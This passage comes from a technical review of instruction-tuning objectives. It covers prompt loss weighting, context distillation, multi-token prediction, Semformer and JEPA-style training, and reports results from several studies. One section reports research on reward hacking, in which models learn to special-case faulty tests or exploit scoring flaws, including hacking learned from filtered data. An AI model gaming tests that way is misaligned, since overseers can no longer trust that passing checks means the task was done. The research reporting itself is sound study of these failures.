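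| Alpagasus Dolly (2,996) | 46.58 | 48.95 | 13.42 | 15.11 |
| LIMA (1,030) | 48.79 | 49.60 | 33.06 | 32.94 |

The paper's headline claim of a gain of over 100% comes from the first row, where the win rate more than doubled from a very low starting point. On the standard tasks, untuned Llama-2 scored 49.32, so ordinary tuning had lowered its score with every dataset. Instruction modelling mostly reduced that drop, and only the LIMA model scored higher than the untuned one.

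The method helped most when the instructions were long and the responses short. It improved the win rate more on a set of scientific tasks, where instructions are almost 25 times as long as responses, than on the Tulu V2 dataset, where they are about half as long. When Shi and colleagues took samples of different sizes from Tulu V2, keeping instructions about 10 times as long as responses, the method also helped more with smaller samples.

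They attribute the gains to less overfitting. After training on LIMA, the average loss on the training responses was slightly higher with instruction modelling than without it (1.45 against 1.37), but the loss on responses from Tulu V2 was lower (1.17 against 1.32). Models trained with instruction modelling also reproduced their training responses less closely. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model's predictions also prevented most of the damage on standard tasks, but it reduced the LIMA model's win rate on open-ended requests from 2.58% to 0.06% on a harder version of AlpacaEval.

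Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested ten prompt weights from 0 to 1 on two LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters and three datasets, whose responses were on average 0.08, 3.27 and 7.83 times as long as the prompts. The weight had a statistically significant effect only for the dataset with short responses, where their fitted curve peaked at a weight of about 0.24. It changed scores by less than two percentage points on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, and by around 20 points on tests with long answers, where weights near 1 did best.

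The way Huerta-Enochian and Ko made the short-response dataset probably explains much of that 20-point gain. They reversed examples with long responses, so that the model received the answer and had to write the question. In one example, the prompt contains a passage about how to find out who leads South Korea, and the response is "Who is the President of South Korea?" The original answer is now in the prompt, so scoring the prompt trains the model to write long answers. Two other datasets showed a similar pattern, but Huerta-Enochian and Ko had reversed those examples too.

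OpenAI had offered a prompt weight in its fine-tuning service, with a default of 0.01, and described it as a way to stabilise training on short responses. Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that small weights made the training loss less stable. However, small weights kept the model's parameters closer to their pretrained values, and weights above about 0.1 reduced memorisation of the training responses. They concluded that prompt weighting limits overfitting in a way other common methods don't. This held when they rescaled each benchmark to its own range, but prompt weighting did no better than the alternatives on the plain average. They ran each setting with a single random seed.

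In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) varied the response weight as well and called the method Weighted Instruction Tuning. They trained 525 models, covering 35 pairs of weights for each of 15 combinations of pretrained model and dataset. Judged by average score on five benchmarks, the ordinary loss was not the best for any combination, and equal weights of 1 were best for only one. The best weights improved the score by an average of 6.55% relative to ordinary tuning. Six combinations improved by more than 10%, and the other nine by less than 5%.

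These figures compare the ordinary loss with whichever of the 35 pairs of weights scored highest on the same benchmarks. Picking the highest of 35 noisy scores would produce some gain even if the weights made no difference. The result for Mistral-7B tuned on Tülu-v2 gives a rough idea of how much. The best prompt weight there was zero, so the best-scoring loss was the ordinary loss multiplied by a constant. Both losses have the same minimum, but the score still rose from 63.69 to 64.69. The largest gain, from 53.24 to 64.02 for Mistral-7B on Alpaca data, seems too big to explain this way.

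Chatterjee and colleagues also found that higher prompt weights went with responses that were longer relative to their prompts, the opposite of what the two 2024 studies found. This is very weak evidence because it rests on a rank correlation of 0.5 across three datasets. With three items and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

### Benchmark scores and the use of content

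None of the three studies compared instructions with similar wording but different meanings, so they can't show whether scoring the prompt makes a model rely more on content. A few of their results provide indirect evidence.

The most relevant benchmark is IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response meets explicit requirements, such as a word limit. In Chatterjee and colleagues' tests, the best prompt weight averaged 0.48 on IFEval, higher than on any other benchmark, and the best response weight was lower, at 0.43. This is some evidence that scoring the prompt helps models follow instructions. But a model could also do well on IFEval by linking familiar phrases with familiar formats.

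Chatterjee and colleagues also measured how much their models' behavior changed when prompts with the same intent contained spelling errors or had different wording or formatting. Lower response weights consistently made the models less sensitive to these changes. This is the result we would want on the rewording half of the two-way test, but a model whose output depended less on its prompts overall would also become less sensitive.

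In the most extreme setting, they gave the responses a weight of zero and trained on prompts alone. Models trained this way on Tülu-v2 still outperformed the untuned models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. Models trained on the two smaller datasets improved mainly on IFEval. Together with the response tuning results, this means that training on prompts alone or responses alone can make a model better at following instructions, as we would expect if pretraining had already taught it most of the connection between the two.

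They also found that ordinary tuning makes prompts less probable under the model while barely changing the probability of the responses, and suggest that this may harm the model's understanding of instructions. However, predicting the next word of a request is a different task from understanding the finished request, and a model can assign a request low probability and still understand it.

Scoring the prompt therefore seems to help mostly by reducing overfitting. That could still help against the kind of shortcut Puli and colleagues found, in which a model memorises the counterexamples to a cue. To test this, researchers could plant a cue with a few counterexamples, vary the prompt weight and measure how often the model follows the cue.

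### Training with the instruction hidden

Hiding the instruction is a more basic change. When a model trains on its own responses to an instruction, the average gradient is zero if the instruction is visible, but if it is hidden, the average gradient comes from the difference the instruction makes to the model's predictions. Context distillation uses this difference to train the instruction's effect into the model's parameters. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) introduced the idea, and *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) developed it into a general training method.

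The method starts with two copies of the same model, a teacher that stays fixed and a student that learns. Suppose a developer wants formal replies to customer complaints. The teacher reads a complaint $x$ together with the instruction $i$ to reply formally, and writes a response $r$. The student reads the complaint without the instruction, followed by the teacher's response. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by lowering

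$$L(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid i, x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})\right).$$

The loss is zero only when the student gives every token the same probability without the instruction as the teacher does with the instruction. The student can't see the instruction, so training can lower the loss only by changing the student's parameters.

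A developer could also train the student only on words sampled from the teacher, but the teacher's full probabilities give a steadier signal. In the earlier example, the model replied formally with probability 0.95 with the instruction and 0.30 without it. A formal sample therefore gives an error of 0.70 and an informal one gives −0.30, which average to 0.65 over many samples. Matching the probabilities gives 0.65 every time. Storing a probability for every word in the vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so Snell and colleagues approximated each distribution with 100 sampled tokens.

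They tested the method on ten language tasks with an instruction-tuned T5 model of 11 billion parameters. The teacher saw a description of the task and four worked examples, two good and two bad, while the student saw only the input. The teacher scored 43.4 on overlap with reference answers. The student scored 9.0 before training, because it couldn't tell what the task was, and 34.7 afterwards. Training closed about three quarters of the gap, even though the student's inputs were about 11 times shorter than the teacher's.

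The student can also learn from text the teacher writes for itself. In one experiment, the teacher worked through eight-digit additions step by step, and the student learned to give the final answer directly. The student sees neither the instruction nor the working during this training, so it can't copy the answer from the working.

### A shortcut inside context distillation

Another experiment by Snell and colleagues shows that a student can learn a new shortcut even when the instruction is hidden. They trained the student to associate four classification tasks with index numbers. The teacher saw the full instruction, while the student saw only an index, such as "[0]", and the text to classify. Once the student had learned which index went with which task, they shuffled the indices and trained it again on the new assignments.

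In the simple version, each index always came with texts from its own task. If "[0]" meant judging sentiment and always came with film reviews, the student could ignore the index and judge the sentiment of anything that looked like a review. To check for this, the experimenters gave the student the wrong index and measured how often it still did the task that usually went with the text. In the mixed version, every index came with texts from all four tasks during training. These are the accuracies in percent:

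| Model | Right index | Wrong index (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 81 | not tested |
| Student before the second training | 49 | 48 |
| Student, simple version | 68 | 61 |
| Student, mixed version | 70 | 16 |

With the right index, the two students look almost the same. Giving them the wrong index shows that the first relied mostly on the kind of text, while the second had learned to use the index. Both trained with the same method and objective, so the change in the data removed the shortcut. Wang, Jiang and colleagues got a similar result when they swapped system text and user text.

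Context distillation also does not correct how the teacher interprets the instruction. If the teacher replies in French because the instruction mentions Paris, the student will learn to reply in French without seeing any mention of Paris. Hiding the instruction prevents the student from using its wording as a shortcut, but the student can still learn the effects of the teacher's shortcut.

### Learning from the student's own responses

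In the original method, the student still trains with teacher forcing, since it sees the correct beginning of each response. When it later writes a reply itself and opens with "Hey", it has to continue from a beginning that the teacher would rarely have written. Newer versions let the student write the response during training. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) treats the two as versions of the same objective, which differ only in whether the teacher or the student produces the text. For a response $r$ from the student, the loss has the same form as before, but the expectation is now over

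$$r \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \quad \text{instead of} \quad r \sim P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid i, x).$$

In this version, the student writes the response and the teacher only reads it, with the instruction in view. The student is then trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. In that study, the hidden text contains lessons from the model's earlier interactions instead of a fixed instruction.

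In the formality example, about 70% of the student's first attempts would be informal, so training would cover the student's own mistakes. The teacher would give "Hey" a low probability, which corrects the first word. The teacher's probabilities for the following words may be less useful, because a model told to write formally may still continue an informal letter in the same style.

A more serious problem arises when the teacher gives high probabilities to bad text. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sorted a student's initial responses into ten groups by how strongly the teacher favoured them. The most favoured responses were longer and more repetitive than the rest, often hit the length limit, and were almost never correct. They were rare at first, but training made them more common until the student's performance collapsed. Leaving such responses out of training let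 the student recover, and a student that started with cleaner responses avoided the collapse.

This kind of training therefore trains the student on the beginnings it will have to continue in use. However, the teacher has to score text unlike its own, and its probabilities may be a poor guide to the quality of that text.

### Text or behavior as the target

Scoring the prompt trains a model to predict the text of an instruction, while context distillation trains it to reproduce the instruction's effects. Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared these targets in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, where they tried to replace a long system prompt with a single learned token. They trained only the token's embedding, the list of numbers the model reads in place of a word, and left the model's parameters unchanged.

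Earlier researchers had trained such tokens to make a model write out a text of thousands of words. Dong and colleagues explain that this isn't enough because the token triggers recitation, whereas the original system prompt makes the model play a role or solve a problem in a certain way. A model given the token can therefore recite the prompt correctly but answer a user's question completely differently than it would with the prompt itself.

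Their own method has two parts. They first train a separate token, [AE], that tells the model to repeat whatever came before it. They then train the replacement token, [BE], so that the model can reconstruct the system prompt $s_1, \dots, s_m$ from [BE] followed by [AE]:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(s_j \mid \text{[BE]}, \text{[AE]}, s_1, \dots, s_{j-1}).$$

Because [AE] carries the command to repeat, [BE] is free to represent the prompt's content. The second part is context distillation. The model answers a user's question $q$ with the full system prompt in view, and [BE] learns to produce the same token probabilities in place of the prompt:

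$$L_{\text{behavior}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P(\cdot \mid s, q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \text{[BE]}, q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})\right).$$

The total loss weights the behavior term at 0.9 and the text term at 0.1. When the trained model is used, it receives only [BE] and the question.

Dong and colleagues tested each part separately. In the role-play test, the system prompt describes a character, and GPT-4o compares the model's answers with reference answers. In the mathematics test, the system prompt contains worked examples. The table shows the win rate for role-play and the accuracy for mathematics, in percent.

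| System prompt or replacement | Llama-3.1-8B, role-play | Llama-3.1-8B, maths | Qwen3-4B, role-play | Qwen3-4B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.37 | 73.67 | 38.75 | 69.97 |
| Full system prompt | 69.29 | 81.98 | 94.50 | 82.42 |
| Token trained on text, without [AE] | 21.41 | 2.46 | 52.24 | 64.15 |
| Token trained on text, with [AE] | 19.45 | 2.45 | 59.15 | 66.24 |
| Token trained on behavior | 55.12 | 76.64 | 71.78 | 77.80 |
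| Token trained on both, with [AE] | 66.17 | 81.71 | 92.87 | 83.15 |

Training the token only to reconstruct the text was not enough. With that token, Llama solved about 2% of the mathematics problems, compared with 74% with no system prompt. The token carried some useful information for Qwen, which played its roles better with it than without it. Training on behavior worked much better in every column.

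The text target was still useful, because combining it with behavior training gave the best results. Without [AE], however, adding the text target often made behavior training worse. It also made training unstable, with mathematics scores ranging from 7% to 41% across five runs of a small Llama model, while the full method stayed within half a point of 43%. Dong and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction term keeps the token close to the prompt's content, while the behavior term determines what the model does with it.

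Their claim that the token retains about 98% of the prompt's performance is generous, because a model with no system prompt already retains much of it. A fairer measure is how much of the difference between no prompt and the full prompt the token recovers. By that measure the result is still striking for a single token, which recovered between 62% and all of the difference across the eight tests, and 65% for Llama-3.1-8B in role-play.

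This result is a reason for caution about using the instruction's text as a training target in instruction tuning, because a model may be able to write out an instruction perfectly without acting on it. The experiment doesn't show that scoring prompts has the same weakness, since Dong and colleagues trained a single embedding in a frozen model. It also doesn't show whether the model follows the system prompt's meaning or its wording, because the token learns to reproduce the effects of both.

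### What the student inherits

A student trained to match a teacher usually can't outperform the teacher, and it also copies the teacher's mistakes. Dong and colleagues generally got better results when the token learned from the model's own answers than when it learned from human reference answers. The exception was their smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, whose own answers were too weak to be a good target.

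Even a small share of bad examples can have lasting effects. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Most of the models it tested didn't learn to hack during reinforcement learning. After they were trained on about 15,600 sample responses, of which 1.2% (fewer than 200) contained a hack, most of the models learned to hack during the same reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model with 7 or 8 billion parameters that didn't.

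Removing bad responses before training may not be enough if the responses were generated with an instruction that is hidden during training, as ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout showed in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with a system prompt that encouraged it to hack, for example by writing code that handled a faulty test as a special case. They sampled ten responses per problem and kept only honest solutions, which left 146 examples. After training on these without the system prompt, the model hacked more often than before.

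The responses still contained traces of the instruction. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that 50% of the reasoning in the filtered examples mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Although the solutions were honest, the model had also learned to reason about the tests.

A made-up example shows how this could increase hacking. Suppose that, before training, a model thinks about passing the tests in 20% of its responses and hacks in 40% of those, so it hacks 8% of the time. After training on the filtered responses, it thinks about the tests in 50% of its responses. It should also be less likely to hack when it does so, since every training example ends honestly. If that rate falls from 40% to 25%, the model now hacks 12.5% of the time. In a model that already thought about the tests in most of its responses,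 training could not increase that share as much, so hacking could fall overall.

The results from other models fit this pattern. Training on the same filtered responses made GPT-4o hack more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini already hacked often, and the same training made them hack less. All the models still hacked more after this training than after what the post calls standard training.

One commenter pointed out a weakness in the comparison with standard training, which kept the system prompt encouraging hacking visible. A visible instruction already accounts for much of the behavior, so we would expect standard training to change the model less. It is therefore less surprising that training on honest responses with the prompt hidden led to nearly as much hacking as standard training on responses that all contained hacks.

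Hacks that slipped through the filter are an unlikely explanation. The researchers looked through many of the examples by hand and removed two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed. They also saw the effect in a multiple-choice version, where it was obvious which answer was the hack. The responses may also have carried statistical traces that only a closely related model would pick up, but the researchers concluded from results on other models that such traces could explain at most part of the effect. Training on the final code alone would be a good test of whether the reasoning is responsible. One commenter predicted that most of the effect would then disappear.

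*Inoculation Prompting* reverses the setup of the reward-hacking study. Its training prompts include the instruction that encourages unwanted behavior, and the prompts used after training leave it out.

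## Training models to predict further ahead or to predict representations

In the path-finding task, the model could predict almost every next node from the revealed part of the answer, and hiding that part with teacherless training made many of the graphs too hard to learn. Training can instead leave that part visible and add a target that it doesn't reveal, such as a token several places ahead or a summary of the whole response. To predict such a target, the model needs information about the rest of the response, which is often found only in the instruction.

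### Several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, the model predicts the next $n$ tokens at each position instead of one. The main body of the network, called the trunk, reads the text so far and produces one internal state. From this state, $n$ output heads (which are unrelated to attention heads) each predict the token at a different future position. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

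$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P^{(i)}_\theta(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

where $P^{(i)}_\theta$ is the prediction of head $i$. With $n = 1$ this is the ordinary loss. The first head is always a normal next-token predictor, so the model can still write one token at a time without the others.

In the earlier graph, the correct path was 7, 3, 9, 4. After reading 7, a model with three heads has to predict 3, 9 and 4 at once. It can copy the goal, 4, from the prompt, but it has to trace the path one step back from 4 to find 9 and two steps back to find 3. The extra heads therefore train the model on the intermediate steps, much as Frydenlund's nearer goal nodes did.

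The heads share the trunk, but each makes its prediction without using the others' choices. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) therefore gives the probability of the whole block as the product of the separate predictions. If the next two words are equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles", that product gives "New Angeles" a probability of 0.25. This matters mostly when developers use all the heads to generate text faster.

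The best-known results at scale come from Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more HumanEval programming problems and 17% more MBPP problems than a comparable next-token model, with no extra training time. The benefit grew with model size and was especially large on tasks that require writing something, such as code. Wyatt and colleagues also list DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, among the multi-token models.

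Better code doesn't show that a model uses its prompt differently. Gloeckle and colleagues also found that multi-token prediction helped induction heads form in small algorithmic tasks, and a model needs little more than an induction head to carry out the path-finding cheat.

Predicting a few tokens ahead also does little to reduce how much of a long response is visible to the model when it makes each prediction. In a 200-token response, an ordinary model predicts only one token, or 0.5%, with none of the response in view. A model with four heads makes 794 predictions, and four of them, again 0.5%, have none of the response in view. Some of the other predictions are harder because up to three tokens before the target are hidden, but a model can often predict that far ahead from the last few visible words.

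### A compressed summary of the whole response

In *Semformer*, Yin, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict a summary of the entire response before seeing any of it. They put a few trainable "planning tokens" between the prompt and the response. This kind of transformer can't look ahead, so it can use only the prompt at those positions.

The summary comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. During training, the encoder reads the correct response and turns it into $k$ short vectors $z_1, \dots, z_k$, one for each planning token. The decoder has to rebuild the response from these vectors. If $h_i$ is the language model's internal state at planning token $i$ and $g$ is a linear layer, the total loss is

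$$L = L_{\text{next}} + L_{\text{rebuild}} + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert z_i - g(h_i) \rVert^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{next}}$ is the usual next-token loss with the planning tokens masked, $L_{\text{rebuild}}$ is the decoder's loss, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the summary. At inference, the model reads the prompt and the planning tokens, then generates text as usual, without the autoencoder.

Yin and colleagues compared this with other training methods on the path-finding task. One alternative predicted three tokens ahead, and another predicted which nodes were on the path but not their order. These are the results for GPT-2 large, in percent:

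| Arms, and nodes per arm | Normal training | Three tokens ahead | Teacherless | Nodes without order | Semformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 20 | 49.2 | 51.0 | 1.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms of 20 | 20.1 | 19.6 | 97.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms of 30 | 19.8 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 99.2 |
| 10 arms of 20 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 85.3 | 99.6 |
| 15 arms of 15 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| 20 arms of 5 | 4.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
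| 20 arms of 10 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 30 arms of 5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Predicting three tokens ahead worked on only one of the eight shapes, and on none with the smaller GPT-2. On an arm of five nodes, the third head has to predict the node just before the goal, which takes one lookup. On an arm of 20, three heads don't reach anywhere near the goal from the start, and later in the path the model can follow edges forward from the revealed nodes. But the method also failed on 30 arms of five nodes, so the length of the path isn't the only obstacle. (Huang, Zhou and colleagues got it to work on two arms of five nodes with more data.)

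Models with Semformer's planning tokens but no summary to predict stayed at chance, so the extra computation the tokens provide before the answer doesn't explain the result. The order of the nodes doesn't seem essential, since predicting them as an unordered set also worked well on most shapes. The two successful methods share a target that covers the whole response. Training details also matter. Teacherless training scored 99.9% here on 20 arms of five nodes, where Bachmann and Nagarajan had reported zero.

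The reconstruction step was necessary. When Yin and colleagues had the language model produce its own target vectors, with no decoder to rebuild the response from them, accuracy on ten arms of 20 nodes fell to 9.6%, which is chance level.

Semformer still learned a fairly narrow rule. After training on graphs with 20 arms of ten nodes, it solved 60.2% of graphs with 21 arms and 2.8% of graphs with 25. It also stayed at chance on graphs with ten arms of 40 nodes. That experiment used a different pretrained model because the prompts were too long for GPT-2.

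On ordinary text the gains were much smaller. Yin and colleagues trained models of 125 million parameters from scratch on web pages, choosing at random where each text's "prompt" ended. On Wikipedia text, perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, fell from 37.5 to 35.6. Most of that gain came without the summary target, since a model with only the planning tokens reached 35.9. The summary mattered more on LAMBADA, which tests long-range dependencies. Perplexity there was 38.8 with the summary, 43.3 with the tokens alone and 42.5 with normal training.

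After fine-tuning on three summarisation datasets, Semformer's overlap with reference summaries was 0.5 to 1.1 points higher than the normal model's. With examples in the prompt, Semformer scored 69.1% at recognising paraphrases, while the normal model scored 57.6%. But about two thirds of the pairs in that test are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "yes" would do almost as well as Semformer. Yin and colleagues say larger models still need testing.

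### Predicting the representation of another text

The summary in Semformer is a representation of the response rather than text. Image researchers have used such targets for some time. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, takes part of an image as input and predicts a network's internal representation of the missing part instead of that part's pixels.

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, adapted this to language models by using pairs of texts that express the same thing in different forms. (A different Huang led the path-finding study.) One text might describe a search pattern in English, such as "lines with a number before a vowel", and the other would be the regular expression, the formal code for that pattern. The network reads each text separately, so neither gives away the other. The loss is

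$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \lambda \, d\big(\mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(\text{text})), \mathrm{Enc}(\text{code})\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Enc}$ is the model's final internal state at the last token, and $d$ is a distance based on the angle between two vectors. For $\mathrm{Pred}$, the same model reads up to four extra tokens after the text and turns its representation into a guess about the code's. These are some of the accuracies after fine-tuning, in percent:

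| Model and task | Token loss only | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, regular expressions | 57.29 | 71.46 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, database queries | 47.52 | 50.55 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, school mathematics | 32.36 | 36.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, regular expressions | 74.55 | 77.16 |
| OLMo-2-7B, regular expressions | 87.26 | 87.75 |

The gain was large for weak models and almost disappeared for strong ones. Huang and colleagues also tuned the new method more heavily. They chose the learning rate that worked best for the ordinary loss, then tried 20 combinations of $\lambda$ and the number of extra tokens. The extra tuning could explain a gain of half a point, but hardly one of 14 points. Their method roughly tripled the compute needed for training.

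This pairing comes closer to rewarding content than any method covered so far, because the English and the code share a meaning but little of their form. But the added term only pulls the representations of matching pairs together. It doesn't push "a number before a vowel" away from "a vowel before a number", so only the token loss requires the model to tell them apart. The model can still rely on an incidental feature of the description if that feature predicts a lot about the code's representation.

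Few datasets come with such pairs, and later methods try to do without them. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, assume that a model's internal states should move in a roughly straight line as it reads. They pick three positions $s < r < t$ at random and add the penalty

$$1 - \cos(h_t - h_r,\; h_r - h_s),$$

which is zero when the states $h_s$, $h_r$ and $h_t$ lie on a line in that order. In one set of regular-expression data, this matched the accuracy of normal fine-tuning with a sixteenth of the examples. Huang and colleagues describe the result as a violation of scaling laws, which is a large claim to rest on one synthetic dataset. The penalty also has no connection to what the instruction asks, since a model that relies on a cue can have perfectly straight trajectories.

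*DLLM-JEPA* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked text. It creates two versions of the same text by masking it to different degrees. It reports a gain of 1.8 points on school mathematics but cautions against comparing its scores directly with those of LLM-JEPA. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) returns to paired data and shows the model stored pairs again during later training. It reports that this improves on LLM-JEPA across four datasets.

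### Why representations can collapse

A network trained to predict representations can reach zero loss by giving every text the same vector, which then contains no information about the text. Researchers call this collapse.

Language may be more prone than images to representation collapse, in which an encoder gives different inputs the same representation. Suppose the next word after "She poured herself a cup of" is equally likely to be "tea" or "coffee", and their representations are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A model that must predict a single point does best with the average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has an average squared error of 0.5. The encoder can remove this error by moving both representations to $(0.5, 0.5)$, but they then no longer distinguish tea from coffee. Next-token prediction doesn't create this incentive, because the model can give each word a probability of 0.5.

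Dinh and Vo (2026) make this argument in *The JEPA Paradox in Language* and test it on a text model trained only to predict representations. They took two standard precautions. A second encoder produced the targets, and its parameters were a slow moving average of the first encoder's. A stop-gradient kept the loss from changing the second encoder directly, so the model couldn't immediately make its targets easier.

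The representations collapsed anyway. On held-out text, a measure of how many independent directions they used fell from about 4.7 to 1.6. In a separate comparison on 3 million sentences, simple classifiers trained on the representations scored 50.0% at judging film reviews and 33.3% at natural language inference, which is chance on both. Classifiers trained on representations from BERT, which learned from the same sentences by predicting missing words, scored 81.9% and 59.7%. Methods that discourage redundant or constant features reached 59% to 64% on the reviews. Dinh and Vo didn't try to find the best settings for their model, so their results show a strong tendency to collapse but don't prove that collapse is unavoidable.

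The usual precautions against collapse may be more similar than they appear. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) analyses a linear model in which seven ways of preventing collapse all act on a single quantity, and the representations escape collapse when that quantity exceeds 1.

LLM-JEPA prevents collapse by keeping the token loss, which requires the same internal states to predict the next token as well. Semformer's decoder helps prevent collapse in a similar way. When Huang and colleagues removed the token loss, the model produced only empty output. That doesn't prove collapse, because without the token loss nothing trained the model to write regular expressions. They also found that, after normal LLM-JEPA training, a linear map could predict the code's representation from the text's with very little error, and took this as a sign of useful structure. A partial collapse would also reduce the error,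 because vectors that barely vary are easy to predict.

### When predicting the next state is enough

A natural question is whether a model that predicts its own next internal state well must also predict the next token well. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, answers it mathematically. Write $z_t$ for the internal state, or latent, after token $t$, and $f$ for a function that predicts the next one. The latent loss is

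$$R_1(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(z_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

If the latent contains everything in the earlier text that affects the true probabilities of the next token, a suitable output layer can turn it into those probabilities, which are the best possible predictions. If the latent also has no redundant dimensions and changes linearly apart from unpredictable noise, minimising $R_1$ finds the correct rule for how it changes. The theorem assumes that the latent contains this information, and a low $R_1$ doesn't show that it does.

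In the extreme case, collapse, the latent is constant. $R_1$ is then zero, but the model can do no better than predict each token by its overall frequency. In a less extreme case, two different prompts might produce the same latent. Suppose that the answer must begin with Ana for "oldest first" and Ben for "youngest first", and that the two instructions are equally common. If both produce the same latent, no output layer can tell them apart. The best it can do is give each name a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\ln 2$, while a latent that distinguished the instructions would allow a loss of zero.

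A model that predicts the next token perfectly can also predict its own latent states poorly. Part of these states may drift at random without the output layer using it. The drift never affects the token loss, but when the model runs for several steps on its own predicted states, the error in that part grows with each step. In one of Hong's examples, the error is 1 after one step and 8 after eight.

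Whether a latent satisfies Hong's condition depends on the training data. If a cue and the content always agree in training, a latent that encodes only the cue can contain everything needed to predict the training responses. It then satisfies the condition, but the model will still go wrong when the cue and the content disagree.

### Shortcuts in continuous thoughts

Some models already run for several steps on their own internal states. In COCONUT (chain of continuous thought), the model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input instead of writing out a reasoning step. Training starts with written reasoning steps and gradually replaces them with these internal states.

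Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, planted cues in the data they used to train Llama 3 8B this way. In one experiment, option C was the correct answer to about 75% of the multiple-choice training questions. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were then C, compared with about 30% after training on the original questions.

In the other experiment, each training question came with a passage full of information about the correct answer, though the passage didn't state that it was the answer. At test time, the passage could be about the right answer or a wrong one. The approximate accuracies were:

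| Training questions | Passage about the right answer | No passage | Passage about a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without passages | just over 60% | just over 60% | just over 60% |
| With passages | nearly 100% | 13% | nearly 0% |

The model had learned to answer with whatever the passage was about. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the continuous thoughts caused this. After the first round of training, which used only written reasoning, 20% of the model's errors followed the misleading passage. After the next round, nearly 100% did. But by then the model had also trained longer on the same misleading data. The main results don't include a model trained for equally long with written reasoning, so they don't show whether the continuous thoughts made a difference.

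Another of their experiments makes it less likely that the shortcut depended on the thoughts themselves. Swapping continuous thoughts between questions in a separately trained Llama 3 8B changed only 17.9% of the answers and left accuracy at about 61%. Swapping written reasoning changed 52.8% of the answers and lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. If the thoughts have so little effect on the answer, the model probably answered directly from the passage. Zhang and colleagues call their own explanation largely speculative.

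A different target would not have discouraged the model from relying on the passage, because the passage predicted the answer in every training example. The same is true of the earlier example, in which a model learns to reply in French whenever the prompt mentions Paris. In its training data, the mention of Paris predicts French whether the target is the first token of the response, the fourth token or a compressed summary of the whole response. Predicting further ahead can weaken a visible-text shortcut, because the earlier part of the response no longer gives away the target. It does not weaken this wording shortcut unless the data also include prompts about Paris with replies in English.

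### Tests on natural instructions

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from planning problems and general benchmarks. Semformer was tested on graphs, ordinary text, classification and summarisation, while the main reported gains from multi-token prediction are on programming problems. LLM-JEPA and its successors have been applied mostly to a few narrow kinds of request, such as translating a description into code.

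*L-MTP* (2025), a multi-token prediction method that skips some positions, comes closest to ordinary instruction tuning. It trains models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, code and Alpaca-GPT4, a set of varied instructions. Its tests include IFEval, which doesn't compare instructions that have the same wording but different meanings.

The regular-expression data would suit that comparison well, because descriptions such as "a number before a vowel" and "a vowel before a number" contain the same words but need different code. Huang and colleagues report overall accuracy on these data, so we can't tell whether their 14-point gain came from distinguishing such descriptions better or from making fewer coding errors.

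## Training on pairs of prompts that separate wording from meaning

When a cue and the content always agree in training, new examples can separate them where a new training target can't.

### One set of four prompts

Suppose a dataset contains requests to sort three people by age: Ana is 20, Ben is 30 and Cal is 40. Every request for youngest first begins with "Please", and no request for oldest first does. A model can then get the order right by checking for "Please". Two more prompts complete the set:

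| | Youngest first | Oldest first |
|---|---|---|
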